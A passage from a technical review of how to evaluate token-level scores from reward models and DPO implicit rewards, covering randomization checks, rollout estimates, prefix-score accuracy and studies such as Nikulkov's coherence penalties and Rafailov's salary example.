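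### Randomizing the model

A check that takes less work is to test whether a method's scores depend on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the attributions before and after. If the attributions hardly change, they can't reflect what the model learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a companion test that retrains the model on shuffled labels. For a reward model, that would mean choosing the winner of each training pair at random.

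Passing a randomization test shows only that the scores depend on the weights or labels, and unfaithful scores can depend on them too. Failing is less conclusive than it looks, because the results can also depend on the task and data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found this for weight randomization. On tasks designed to control for the effect, an attribution method that did poorly on the original test also passed.

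### Sampling the rest of the response

Rollouts can directly test whether token scores track value. The tester samples N continuations from a stated policy just before a token and N more just after it, then averages the final rewards in each set. The change in the average estimates the token's effect. The test shows whether token scores predict the reward model's own final score if that score is used as the reward, or whether they predict correct answers if the reward comes from an answer key.

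When each continuation simply succeeds or fails and the true success rate is p, the standard error of one estimate is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

A token's effect is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. At a success rate of 50%, the errors in percentage points are:

| Continuations from each point | Error of one estimate | Error of a token's effect |
|---|---|---|
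| 16 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| 256 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Most tokens' effects are far smaller than the errors in the first three rows. If the policy wrote the response, the squared advantages of all its tokens add up to p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of success at the start. With 1,000 tokens and a p of 50%, the typical (root-mean-square) effect of a token is therefore only 1.6 percentage points. If a few tokens have large effects, the others must have even smaller ones. Reducing two standard errors to 2 points takes 5,000 continuations from just before the token and 5,000 from just after it, and a test with that threshold would still miss a 2-point effect half the time. Testing every token in the response this way would take about five million continuations, even with neighboring tokens sharing them.

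The scores of neighboring tokens also share an estimate. If the value measured after token 10 is too high by chance, token 10 looks helpful and token 11 looks harmful. Alternating gains and losses may therefore be just noise.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 4,047 GPU-hours to sample 64 continuations at the tokens of 1,610 responses to math problems from seven models. They flagged a token as a "cliff" if the success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points plus 1.645 standard errors, so the smallest drop they could flag was about 18 points. They found 709 cliffs, fewer than one for every two responses. Raising the fixed part of the threshold from 10 to 20 points left 202 cliffs.

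Picking the largest drops from noisy estimates also exaggerates them, because a drop is more likely to be picked when noise has inflated it. Ko and colleagues therefore checked the first cliff in each failed response by sampling new continuations. For one model on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from just before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from just after it. But a real drop in value may not be an error. In one response, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, and neither token was the miscalculated number, 443.

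Rollout estimates should also be repeated to see whether they agree. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measured the effects of 172 actions in a text-based household game twice, with 16 continuations per option each time. The two sets of estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33, and only 3 of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. This probably means that the large effects were repeatable but the order of the many small ones was not. If the sampling errors are independent, even the true effects would correlate with one set of estimates at only about 0.86 (the square root of 0.74). Single tokens usually matter less than whole actions, so their effects should be even harder to measure.

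Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the noise. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, submitted identical batches twice with the same seeds, at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. The sign of the estimated effect differed in 9–23% of the cases that counted, mostly because one run gave zero and the other didn't. The usual practice of feeding the text back in as a new prompt raised the disagreement by another 14–28 percentage points. Small rounding differences can change a sampled token and then everything after it. Software that keeps the rounding the same eliminated the disagreement. Matteson found that averages over many tokens were largely safe, but lists of "critical" tokens changed considerably.

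### Cheaper checks on unfinished text

A tester can measure pairwise accuracy on half-finished responses without new sampling, by cutting both responses in each preference pair at the halfway point and counting how often the half from the preferred response scores higher. Chance is 50%, and the best possible result is usually below 100% because the decisive difference may come in the second half. High accuracy shows that prefix scores carry information about the outcome, though this information may be about style or formatting. It doesn't validate the differences between prefix scores within a response, because adding an arbitrary number to each score that depends only on its relative position in the response would change those differences but leave every halfway comparison the same.

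Nikulkov also tests whether prefix scores are conditional expectations, meaning that each equals the average final score of responses that begin that way. Three things should then be true:

- The average gap between prefix score and final score is zero (no bias).
- The squared gap shrinks, on average, as more of the response appears.
- The residual, which is the final score minus the prefix score, is uncorrelated with the prefix score.

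The last check catches errors that cancel out in the first. Suppose responses with a prefix score of +1 end at +2 on average, and those with −1 end at −2. There is no overall bias, but the residual rises with the score because the prefix scores are too close to zero.

Nikulkov plots bias separately for preferred and rejected responses, but even perfect expectations would be too low for the preferred responses and too high for the rejected ones, because the label contains information about text still to come. Only the average over both groups tests for bias. A model can also pass all three checks with uninformative scores, for instance by giving every prefix the overall average until the last sentence. A reward model that consistently favors flattery can pass too, since the target is the model's own final score.

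### Agreement with marked errors

Tests against span labels treat the lowest token-level scores as predictions of error. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen token marked as an error has a worse score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) uses Recall@K, the share of the K worst-scoring tokens that are marked, where K is the total number of marked tokens.

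Suppose an annotator marks only "13" in the invented response "4 × 3 = 13, total 18". The attribution scores were −0.2 for "13", −1.1 for "18" and zero or higher for the other six tokens. "13" scores lower than six of the seven unmarked tokens, so the AUC is 6/7, or 0.86. But the lowest-scoring token is "18", so Recall@1 is 0. If a second annotator marks both "13" and "18", AUC and Recall@2 are both 1 with the same scores.

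AUC can overstate how well a score finds errors when errors are rare. If a 1,000-token response has one error and 50 other tokens score worse, the AUC is still 0.95, but a reader checking the worst-scoring tokens first would go through 50 false alarms before reaching the error. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) adds average precision, which summarizes what share of the flagged tokens are real errors as more tokens are flagged. The chance level for average precision is the share of tokens that people marked as errors, so results from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

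First-error F1 applies to steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to identify the earliest wrong step in a math solution or report that there is none. The F1 is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that never reports an error gets 0. A model that finds the first error in 6 of 10 faulty solutions and clears 9 of 10 error-free ones gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72.

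Turning token-level scores into such verdicts requires a rule and a threshold. Nikulkov chose both by their F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, following Zheng and colleagues. The test therefore uses error labels even when the reward model was trained without them, and the result on that part isn't independent of those labels.

Disagreement among annotators limits, in practice, how closely a score can match their labels. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement, so the remaining ones are probably easier to judge. Even among the faulty solutions they kept from the hardest source, the first three experts all agreed on only 48%. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared the words that six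 professional editors changed in the same translations. One editor's changes predicted another's with an average precision of 0.28, compared with 0.17 by chance. A token score can exceed 0.28 if it captures what editors have in common, but an average precision far below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the score has failed. With only one editor's labels, the error margins of the best methods largely overlapped.

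Researchers can avoid disagreement about where the errors are by planting them. Rei and colleagues inserted wrong numbers, names and negations into correct translations. These severe errors were generally easier to find than natural ones, so success with them may overstate how well a method works on ordinary text.

### What any score has to beat

Testers need to compare a token score's results with those of trivial scores. The simplest trivial score is uniform credit, which gives every token the same score and has an AUC of 0.5. Its AUC can rise above 0.5 when testers add up scores within each step, because longer steps then get larger totals and have more places where a mistake can occur.

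Token position alone is often a stronger baseline. Zheng and colleagues found that a large proportion of first errors occur in the first few steps, so a score that is simply lower for early tokens would catch many of them.

Token rarity, or surprisal, is the negative log of a token's probability under a language model, and it can be computed without a reward model. In the data of Sarti and colleagues, surprisal reaches an average precision of 0.23, about halfway from chance to the average human editor. Comparing scores with surprisal is especially important for implicit rewards, because they are built from the same kind of log-probability. However, rare tokens aren't necessarily harmful. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced a model to begin its solutions with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. The share of correct answers was nearly the same for all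 20, although the tokens' probabilities differed sharply.

Shuffling the scores among the tokens of a response gives a baseline with the same values in random places. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so testers should repeat it many times. Shuffling also removes any link between score and position, so a score that tracks only position will beat the baseline. To rule that out, a tester can swap scores only between tokens at similar points in their responses.

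## Do a standard reward model's scores on unfinished text mean anything?

In Interconnects, Lambert gave a public reward model a harmless sentence one word at a time. The table shows the prefix scores and the prefix differences calculated from them.

| Latest token | Prefix score | Prefix difference |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.344 | – |
| love | 1.152 | −0.192 |
| to | 2.174 | +1.022 |
| walk | −0.385 | −2.559 |
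| the | 0.176 | +0.561 |
| dog | 2.305 | +2.129 |
| , | 1.619 | −0.686 |
| what | −0.201 | −1.820 |
| do | 1.255 | +1.456 |
| you | 2.377 | +1.122 |
| like | 1.179 | −1.198 |
| ? | 1.298 | +0.119 |

The score moves a total of 12.9 points and ends 0.05 below where it started. "I love to walk" gets the lowest score, and a fragment ending in "what do you" gets the highest. Lambert saw no clear reason for the pattern, and adds that people who train models with PPO often give truncated responses less weight because their rewards vary so much.

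### Near chance at the halfway point

A single sentence could be a fluke, but Nikulkov's April 2026 study found similar behavior across a whole test set. The training data were Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, with a tenth held back for testing. Nikulkov started from six sizes of the language model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Llama 3.1 8B, and turned each into several kinds of reward model:

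- a standard one, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss at the last token
- an implicit-reward model, trained with a DPO-style loss
- TC-λ, an earlier method for making successive scores consistent, which its inventors had applied to text classification
- the study's own "temporally coherent" model.

Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs the model ranked correctly, first from the full responses and then from the first half of each response.

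| Base model | Standard | Implicit reward | TC-λ | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
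| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | – | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

Standard reward models rank half-finished responses little better than chance. Other models trained on the same pairs rank them with up to 88.9% accuracy, so the unfinished text contains plenty of useful information. The standard models either don't extract that information by the halfway point or don't reflect it in their scores.

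Nikulkov calls their intermediate outputs noise, which is slightly too strong for the two largest. With about 8,000 test pairs, sampling error is around 0.6 percentage points, so 60.1% is well above chance. Retraining probably adds more variation than that, since the study reports 51.1% in one place and 53.4% in another for the standard Llama recipe.

Implicit-reward models rank responses cut off halfway much more accurately than standard models do, but they rank full responses 6 to 11 points less accurately. They also improve little with size. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the coherent models beat them on the half responses as well.

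The study also measures how much the scores fluctuate. Each cell in the next table gives the mean squared change in score from one token to the next, then the mean squared difference between an intermediate score and the final one.

| Base model | Standard | Implicit reward | TC-λ | Temporally coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5.35 / 10.70 | 0.00 / 5.59 | 0.62 / 3.24 | 0.64 / 2.18 |
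| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.91 / 6.22 | 0.00 / 6.98 | 0.64 / 3.65 | 0.67 / 3.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.12 / 20.58 | 0.00 / 14.67 | 0.36 / 3.25 | 0.26 / 1.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.27 / 10.68 | 0.00 / 8.73 | 0.34 / 3.88 | 0.23 / 2.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.79 / 5.16 | 0.00 / 4.88 | 0.04 / 1.05 | 0.02 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.99 / 2.10 | 0.00 / 4.78 | – | 0.01 / 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.18 / 13.62 | 0.02 / 56.72 | 0.08 / 2.88 | 0.06 / 1.22 |

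In the standard Qwen3 8B model, a typical token moves the score by about 2.1 points (the square root of 4.27). If two full responses differed by that much, the higher-scoring one would have a predicted 89% chance of being preferred.

An expectation of the final score can't wander like this. Its changes can't be predicted from the text so far, so on average their squares add up to the squared distance between the first score and the last. At 4.27 per token, a 300-token response would typically end about 36 points from where it started. Yet the intermediate scores are typically only about 3.3 points from the final one, so unless nearly all the movement comes in the first few tokens, most of the jumps must cancel out. (The zeros in the implicit-reward column are less impressive than they look, since that model multiplies every log ratio by a β of 0.05.)

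Other researchers have found milder versions of the problem. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The researchers cut both responses in each pair to the same number of tokens. The preferred response scored higher in 57% of pairs when cut to 5 tokens and in 60% when cut to 50.

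Xie and colleagues also compared the reward models' choices between fragments with human preferences, which they approximated with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. The judges' choices matched the final preference in fewer than 45% of pairs after 5 tokens and fewer than 65% after 50. So the reward models' scores agreed better with the judges' choices than with the outcome. One plausible explanation is that such a model scores the fragment as if it were the whole reply, without predicting how it will continue.

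Results in mathematics are similar. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), a standard reward model's ability to separate right from wrong solutions varied a lot as it scored longer portions of each solution. A model also trained to predict where a solution was heading improved steadily.

### Training the scores in the middle

Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves the network and the data as they were. For each response, with sg marking a target that training treats as fixed, they are

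lookahead = Σₜ ( r(x, y₁…yₜ) − sg r(x, y) )²

smoothness = Σₜ ( r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − sg r(x, y₁…yₜ) )²

The lookahead term pulls each prefix's score toward the final score, and the smoothness term pulls it toward the next prefix's score. In the main experiments, the lookahead term has a weight of 0.01 and the smoothness term has a weight of 0.1.

Squared error is what turns these targets into expectations. Suppose that half the responses with a certain opening end at +3 and half at −1. The model must give the opening a single score c, at an average cost of

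½(3 − c)² + ½(−1 − c)² = 4 + (1 − c)²

The 4 is the variance of the final scores, which no choice of c can reduce. The rest is zero when c is 1, the average final score. The same split into variance plus squared distance from the mean holds for any set of outcomes, so the best lookahead prediction is always the conditional expectation.

Training for smoothness reaches the same average by working backward from the end. The score just before the end settles at the average of the final scores that can follow it. The score one token earlier settles at the average of those averages, which is again the average final score, and so on back to the first token. Both targets are standard for training a value function in reinforcement learning. Training toward the final score is called Monte Carlo learning, and training toward the next token's score is called temporal-difference learning.

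If the targets weren't held fixed, training could move both sides of the smoothness term. The best score at each token would then lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, so it would lag behind the evidence. With lookahead, the model could also reduce the penalty by making its final score easier to predict. This happened when Nikulkov gave Llama a heavy lookahead weight and let the target move. The mean squared distance to the final score fell to 0.01, but accuracy on full responses dropped from 92.6% to 83.6%.

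That result weakens what Nikulkov treats as the strongest evidence that the coherent models' intermediate scores approximate expectations: their small distance to the final score. This distance also shrinks if the later part of the response doesn't affect the final score. The accuracy table is better evidence, because the coherent models became more accurate on half responses without losing accuracy on full ones.

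Both penalties contribute to the gain. On Llama, the smoothness penalty alone, at its usual weight, raised half-response accuracy to only 61.1%, and the lookahead penalty alone raised it to 77.9%. Using both raised it to 84.7%. Increasing the weights too far makes the final score worse.

Training on prefixes wasn't new. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, had fitted a small reward model to a human rating r̂ between 0 and 1 at every token:

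loss = Σₜ t ( rₜ − r̂ )² / Σₜ t

The factor t makes the last token of a 20-token text count 20 times as much as the first. This method needs a numerical rating for each text, which a preference pair doesn't supply, so Nikulkov uses the reward model's own final score. This trains the prefix scores to predict that final score, including its errors. The prefix scores also depend on responses continuing as they do in the training data.

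### How close do they come to expectations?

Nikulkov ran the three checks for conditional expectations on the coherent model. Early on, the model scored preferred responses below their final scores and rejected responses above theirs, and both gaps narrowed as the responses got longer. Perfect conditional expectations would show the same pattern, so this isn't a clear failure.

The squared error fell steadily through the response but didn't reach zero, because the score often jumps at the end marker. Nikulkov argues that some jump is legitimate because the response could still add a mistake or a correction until the marker appears. But anyone who reads differences between prefix scores as credit will give a large share of it to a token with no content.

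The clearest departure from a true expectation is that the residual (final score minus prefix score) rises with the prefix score, when the two should be uncorrelated. Prefix scores vary too little with the quality of the text so far, so later tokens get credit or blame for quality that was already visible. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't use all the information in the text and that its scores are only approximately expectations of the final score.

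In one example, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's scores are erratic throughout. The coherent model's score drops sharply at "10", then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. Another response lists the ten correct numbers but adds an eleventh, and the coherent model's score falls there too.

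The sequence is still wrong after the recovery. The numbers after the slip get positive differences because the finished response now looks better than a typical response with such a slip. The example is also hand-picked, so it illustrates the accuracy figures but adds little to them.

### Strong correlations with the final score

Prefix scores look much better in two studies of guided decoding. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, propose generating many responses at once and dropping the low-scoring ones early. One of their prompts asks how to hack into a bank account. A response that opens by refusing scores 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that starts to explain how hackers work scores −1.88 and then −0.50.

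In a sample of 1,000 responses, the best one scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that scored below that point would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the best response, though nobody knows the right cutoff in advance. In a test on 100 prompts, Sun and colleagues also found positive correlations between partial and final scores among responses to the same prompt.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report stronger figures in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They generated responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens, and scored them with a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The correlation between partial and final scores was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. They call it a process reward model, but it was trained on preferences between responses, not labels on steps, so the result is relevant to outcome-trained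 models.

A prefix score can correlate strongly with the final score of the same response and still fail to rank two responses. The Bradley-Terry loss leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and that constant can enter both the partial and the final scores. In this invented example, the model ranks every full response correctly:

| Response | Halfway score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, preferred | 2 | 4 |
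| Prompt 1, rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, preferred | −3 | −2 |
| Prompt 2, rejected | −2 | −3 |

Across the four responses, halfway and final scores have a correlation of 0.93, but the halfway scores rank both pairs in the wrong order. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between the prompts, which has no effect on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating correlations within each prompt.

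Human labels add another source of error. Quamar and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, of 0.42 after the first block, which means that partial and final scores put about 71% of pairs in the same order. Suppose that the final scores themselves pick the human choice 72% of the time, as Nikulkov's standard Llama model does when trained and tested on HH-RLHF. If the two kinds of error are independent, the partial scores will match the human choice in

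0.71 × 0.72 + 0.29 × 0.28 = 59%

of pairs. This is within the range that Xie and colleagues measured on the same dataset, so a correlation of 0.51 and a pairwise accuracy below 60% are compatible.

The 0.97 is also easier to reach than it looks, because three blocks make up 96 of at most 128 tokens, and any response that ends within them has a partial score equal to its final score.

None of this fully explains why Nikulkov's standard models are so close to chance on Skywork. Those with 4 billion or more parameters rank at least 90% of full pairs correctly, so at 4 and 8 billion their halfway rankings must be almost unrelated to their final ones. A likely reason is how the models process text. DeBERTa processes text in both directions, so it treats a fragment as a complete input and gives its score at the position where training applied the loss. Nikulkov takes the score at a middle token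 of a left-to-right model, where the standard loss was never applied. This explanation is a guess, since no one has compared the two methods on the same data. In any case, the loss permits any score for an unfinished response, and it would be surprising if every network produced equally useful ones.

### What could give the winner away early?

A reward model could reach 88.9% accuracy from half a response by recognizing style, without evaluating any claims. The opening of a response already shows its tone, its formatting and whether it refuses the request, and the preferred responses in a dataset may tend to share a style. This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies tests it.

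The halfway test cuts each response at half its own length, so the longer response leaves the longer fragment. If the people or models that labeled the data favored long answers, fragment length would be a further clue to the label. Cutting both responses after the same number of tokens, as Xie and colleagues did, removes most of this clue.

Two of Nikulkov's other results are consistent with the suspicion but don't confirm it. A coherent Llama model trained on Skywork ranked 84.6% of half-finished Skywork pairs correctly, but only 58.0% of those from HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on full responses also fell, from 92.1% to 62.6%, so the cause could be a difference in what the two sets of labelers wanted. And when a coherent model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy, the score for "It is Rome" fell over the first two words and recovered at "Rome". The drop reflects the model's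 preference for the bare answer, since "It is" contains no error.

Early cues can also be good reasons to prefer a response. In the hacking example, the first sentence shows most of what a safety-minded reader cares about. A tester could separate substance from style by rewriting both responses in the same style before truncating them, or by checking how well length and formatting alone predict the winner.

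### Prefix differences as rewards

RED, the method of Li and colleagues, turns the prefix differences of an ordinary reward model into training rewards. The reward for token t is

β_c dₜ + (1 − β_c) Rₜ

where dₜ is the prefix difference and Rₜ is the usual reward, which is zero until the last token. A β_c of 1 uses only the differences, and Li and colleagues chose that value in most of their runs.

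Li and colleagues reason that because the model gives an overall score at the end, its earlier outputs are natural running totals. The halfway results cast doubt on this. In the dog-walking sentence, RED would subtract 2.559 points for "walk" and add 2.129 for "dog". In Nikulkov's standard Llama model, a typical token would gain or lose about 3 points, although the score at the halfway point barely predicts which response wins. Li and colleagues used other reward models, which may be less erratic, but they trained them with the same kind of loss.

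Adding up the rewards over a sentence doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is the difference between two prefix scores, and both can be arbitrary. Nikulkov does suggest such sums for coherent models, whose single-token differences may still be too noisy to use as rewards.

Bad prefix scores needn't ruin training, because RED is a form of potential-based shaping. Using the prefix score as the potential lowers the value of each unfinished text by exactly that score. For any token before the last, the advantage becomes

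( r(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ) ) + ( V(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ₊₁) ) − ( V(sₜ) − r(sₜ) ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Every prefix score cancels, which Li and colleagues use to show that RED doesn't change the best policy. But the scores would also cancel if they were replaced with random numbers. With exact value estimates, RED would make no difference to training, so it can help or hurt only because real estimates are inexact.

One of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They added random noise to each token's reward, with the same spread as the rewards within that response, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total unchanged. Training with these noisy rewards still worked better than training with a single reward at the end. The method is evidently robust to noise, but since badly corrupted rewards can also outperform a single final reward, doing so doesn't establish that the original rewards were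 accurate.

Li and colleagues also had twenty annotators each look at ten responses with their token rewards and judge whether the most important words had sensible values. The annotators called 97% of the examples reasonable. But they saw only one set of rewards per response, with no shuffled set for comparison, so the result measures only whether the rewards looked plausible.

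## Do DPO's implicit rewards pick out the tokens that matter?

Nikulkov's tests on half-finished responses showed that a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards carry some information about how a response will turn out. It is harder to establish that the highest and lowest scores fall on the right words. The evidence for this began with three color-coded examples, and much of the evidence against it also consists of examples. The larger measurements are mostly of averages or whole responses.

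### The salary example

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. One poster had asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 in a job interview, been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position, and wanted to know whether to negotiate. They took a correct summary of this post and changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". They then colored every token in the original and altered summaries by its implicit reward.

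The altered words stood out, and the other tokens had similar colors in both summaries. The job title stood out even though it came after the false salary. Rafailov and colleagues saw this as a promising sign that DPO can learn from feedback on whole responses to score their parts separately. They gave two more examples, in which the scores picked out "busted knee" in a summary of a post about shin splints and "iPhone" in a summary of a post about video cameras. In all three cases, the total implicit reward was also higher for the correct summary than for the altered one.

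Three examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and colors without numbers don't show how much the altered words stood out. Rafailov and colleagues called the result qualitative and asked for larger studies. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on database queries, has since cited it as evidence that DPO can, to some extent, direct reward to key tokens.

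### Surprise as a rival explanation

The planted errors were also improbable words. After a request for $38,000 to $45,000, few language models would expect an offer of $250,000. If a token is equally improbable under the trained model and the reference policy, its implicit reward is zero, so surprise alone can't explain the colors. But surprising tokens have more room for large scores. The trained model's probability can't exceed 1, which gives

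β log [ π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) ] ≤ −β log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)

A token's implicit reward in DPO is at most β times its surprisal under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a token that the reference policy gives a 95% chance can score at most +0.005, but one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 can score up to +0.69.

Negative scores have no such limit, but rare tokens also get large ones more easily. If training cuts a token's probability from 95% to 50%, the model's behavior changes drastically, yet the token scores only −0.06. A token whose probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 scores −0.46, though hardly anyone would notice the change in the model's writing.

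A fair test of the salary example would therefore include a true detail that is just as surprising. The post gives the industry average for the job as $41,000, so a tester could add that number to the summary. If "41k" stood out as much as "250k", the scores would be marking unusual content rather than errors.

### Line breaks and missed numbers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, give a math example where DPO's implicit rewards fall on the wrong tokens. They took a preferred and a rejected answer to one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and colored the tokens by implicit reward. The largest rewards went to line breaks in both answers, while important numbers such as "$7", "$133" and the incorrect "$135" did not stand out. This one picture is the main evidence, and they use it to introduce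 a competing method, though an appendix has more examples.

They offer two explanations. One is that a language model's probabilities have to both guide writing and measure reward, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. The other is that dividing by the reference policy's probability adds uncertainty and can produce outliers. The first explanation fits the missed numbers better than it fits the line breaks. If the trained model and the reference policy assign "$135" the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero, even if the number is wrong.

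A third possible explanation for the line breaks is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals. Equal bonuses for line breaks in both responses cancel, so training on that pair does little to remove them.

A large score on a line break can be correct. Ending a line can commit the writer to a conclusion or begin a new step, and ideal DPO would give credit for any resulting change in the response's expected outcome. Zhao and colleagues, whose method learns token weights partly from implicit rewards, found that line breaks in poetry could receive high weights, which they attribute to the line breaks' role in the poem's structure. Rollout estimates could show whether a line break's score in a math solution is justified.

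Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, describe three more failures, all from a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B:

- A prompt asked for "Test" with only the first letter capitalized. The response was entirely in capitals but got a positive score.
- The correct answer to another prompt was one dog. The response gave a different answer, which also got a positive score.
- The correct answer to a third prompt was 4. The response gave that answer, but it didn't get a positive score.

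The first two are hard to defend as error detection. The third may not be a failure, because the score could hardly rise above zero if the reference policy already gave "4" a probability near 1. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to show the benefits of their method. They wrote that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards at the time, and listed the lack of quantitative results as a limitation.

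*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO gave nearly uniform scores to the tokens of a response pair, although it did catch some errors, including a wrong "13". This result also comes from a single pair. The prompt, given in Jiang's 2025 thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, asks for the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are in descending order.

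Most tokens in a response barely change its expected outcome, so even ideal scores would be close to zero almost everywhere. Nearly uniform scores are a problem only if a decisive token doesn't stand out. The choice of color scale can also make scores look more or less uniform. Chen and colleagues rescaled their scores to have a variance of 1, which produces visible contrasts even if the original differences were tiny.

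### The same number as a warning

Researchers don't agree on what a high implicit reward means. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, treat a high reward in a rejected response as a sign of risk, because the trained model has become more likely to produce text that people disliked. Their method sets negative log ratios to zero or close to it, finds tokens that score far above the response's median, and adds a penalty on those tokens to the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues would interpret the same high score as a sign that the token improved the response.

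The two interpretations are compatible if the model is wrong about the token. But a rejected response usually contains many good tokens, and some deserve high scores. We can't tell from a rejection which high scores are mistakes, so Ji and Wan's penalty may also apply to good tokens.

### Extreme ratios on a few tokens

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and responses scored by GPT-4, using values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. They then averaged each vocabulary item's log ratio, which is the implicit reward before multiplication by β, over all its occurrences in the validation data.

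Most averages were somewhat below zero, but a small share of the vocabulary had very different values, and that share grew as β shrank. Liu and colleagues point out that an average of −10 means the trained model cuts a token's probability by a factor of about 22,000. Of the tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end marker had the most negative average. Models with smaller β also generally wrote longer responses, which suggests they had learned a preference for length.

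Part of this pattern follows from the definition, since a smaller β requires a larger log ratio to give the same reward. A log ratio of −10 at β = 0.01 and one of −1 at β = 0.1 both give an implicit reward of −0.1, so extreme ratios don't necessarily mean extreme rewards. The unevenness across the vocabulary is more informative, because it shows that a few tokens can change enormously even when the total divergence is limited.

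A low score for the end marker could accurately reflect the training data if the judge preferred longer answers. An auditor looking for a length bias might find that score useful, but a reader looking for mistakes would see a very low score on a token with no content. The marker's score also varies with context rather than being just a fixed penalty. Liu and colleagues compared the marker's average log-probability in preferred and rejected responses, and the gap was larger under DPO than under a similar method with no reference policy.

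Averaging scores by vocabulary item can't show whether the scores within a response are right. For example, the number "13" might average near zero because its score is strongly negative in wrong answers and positive in correct ones.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact words

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that could explain many of these failures. They compare an implicit reward model with a standard explicit one, which has a scoring layer. Both start from the same language model and are trained on the same preference pairs.

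Razin and colleagues ask how one training step on a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the internal vectors h fixed and train only the last layer. For the explicit model, the change is

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg · h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

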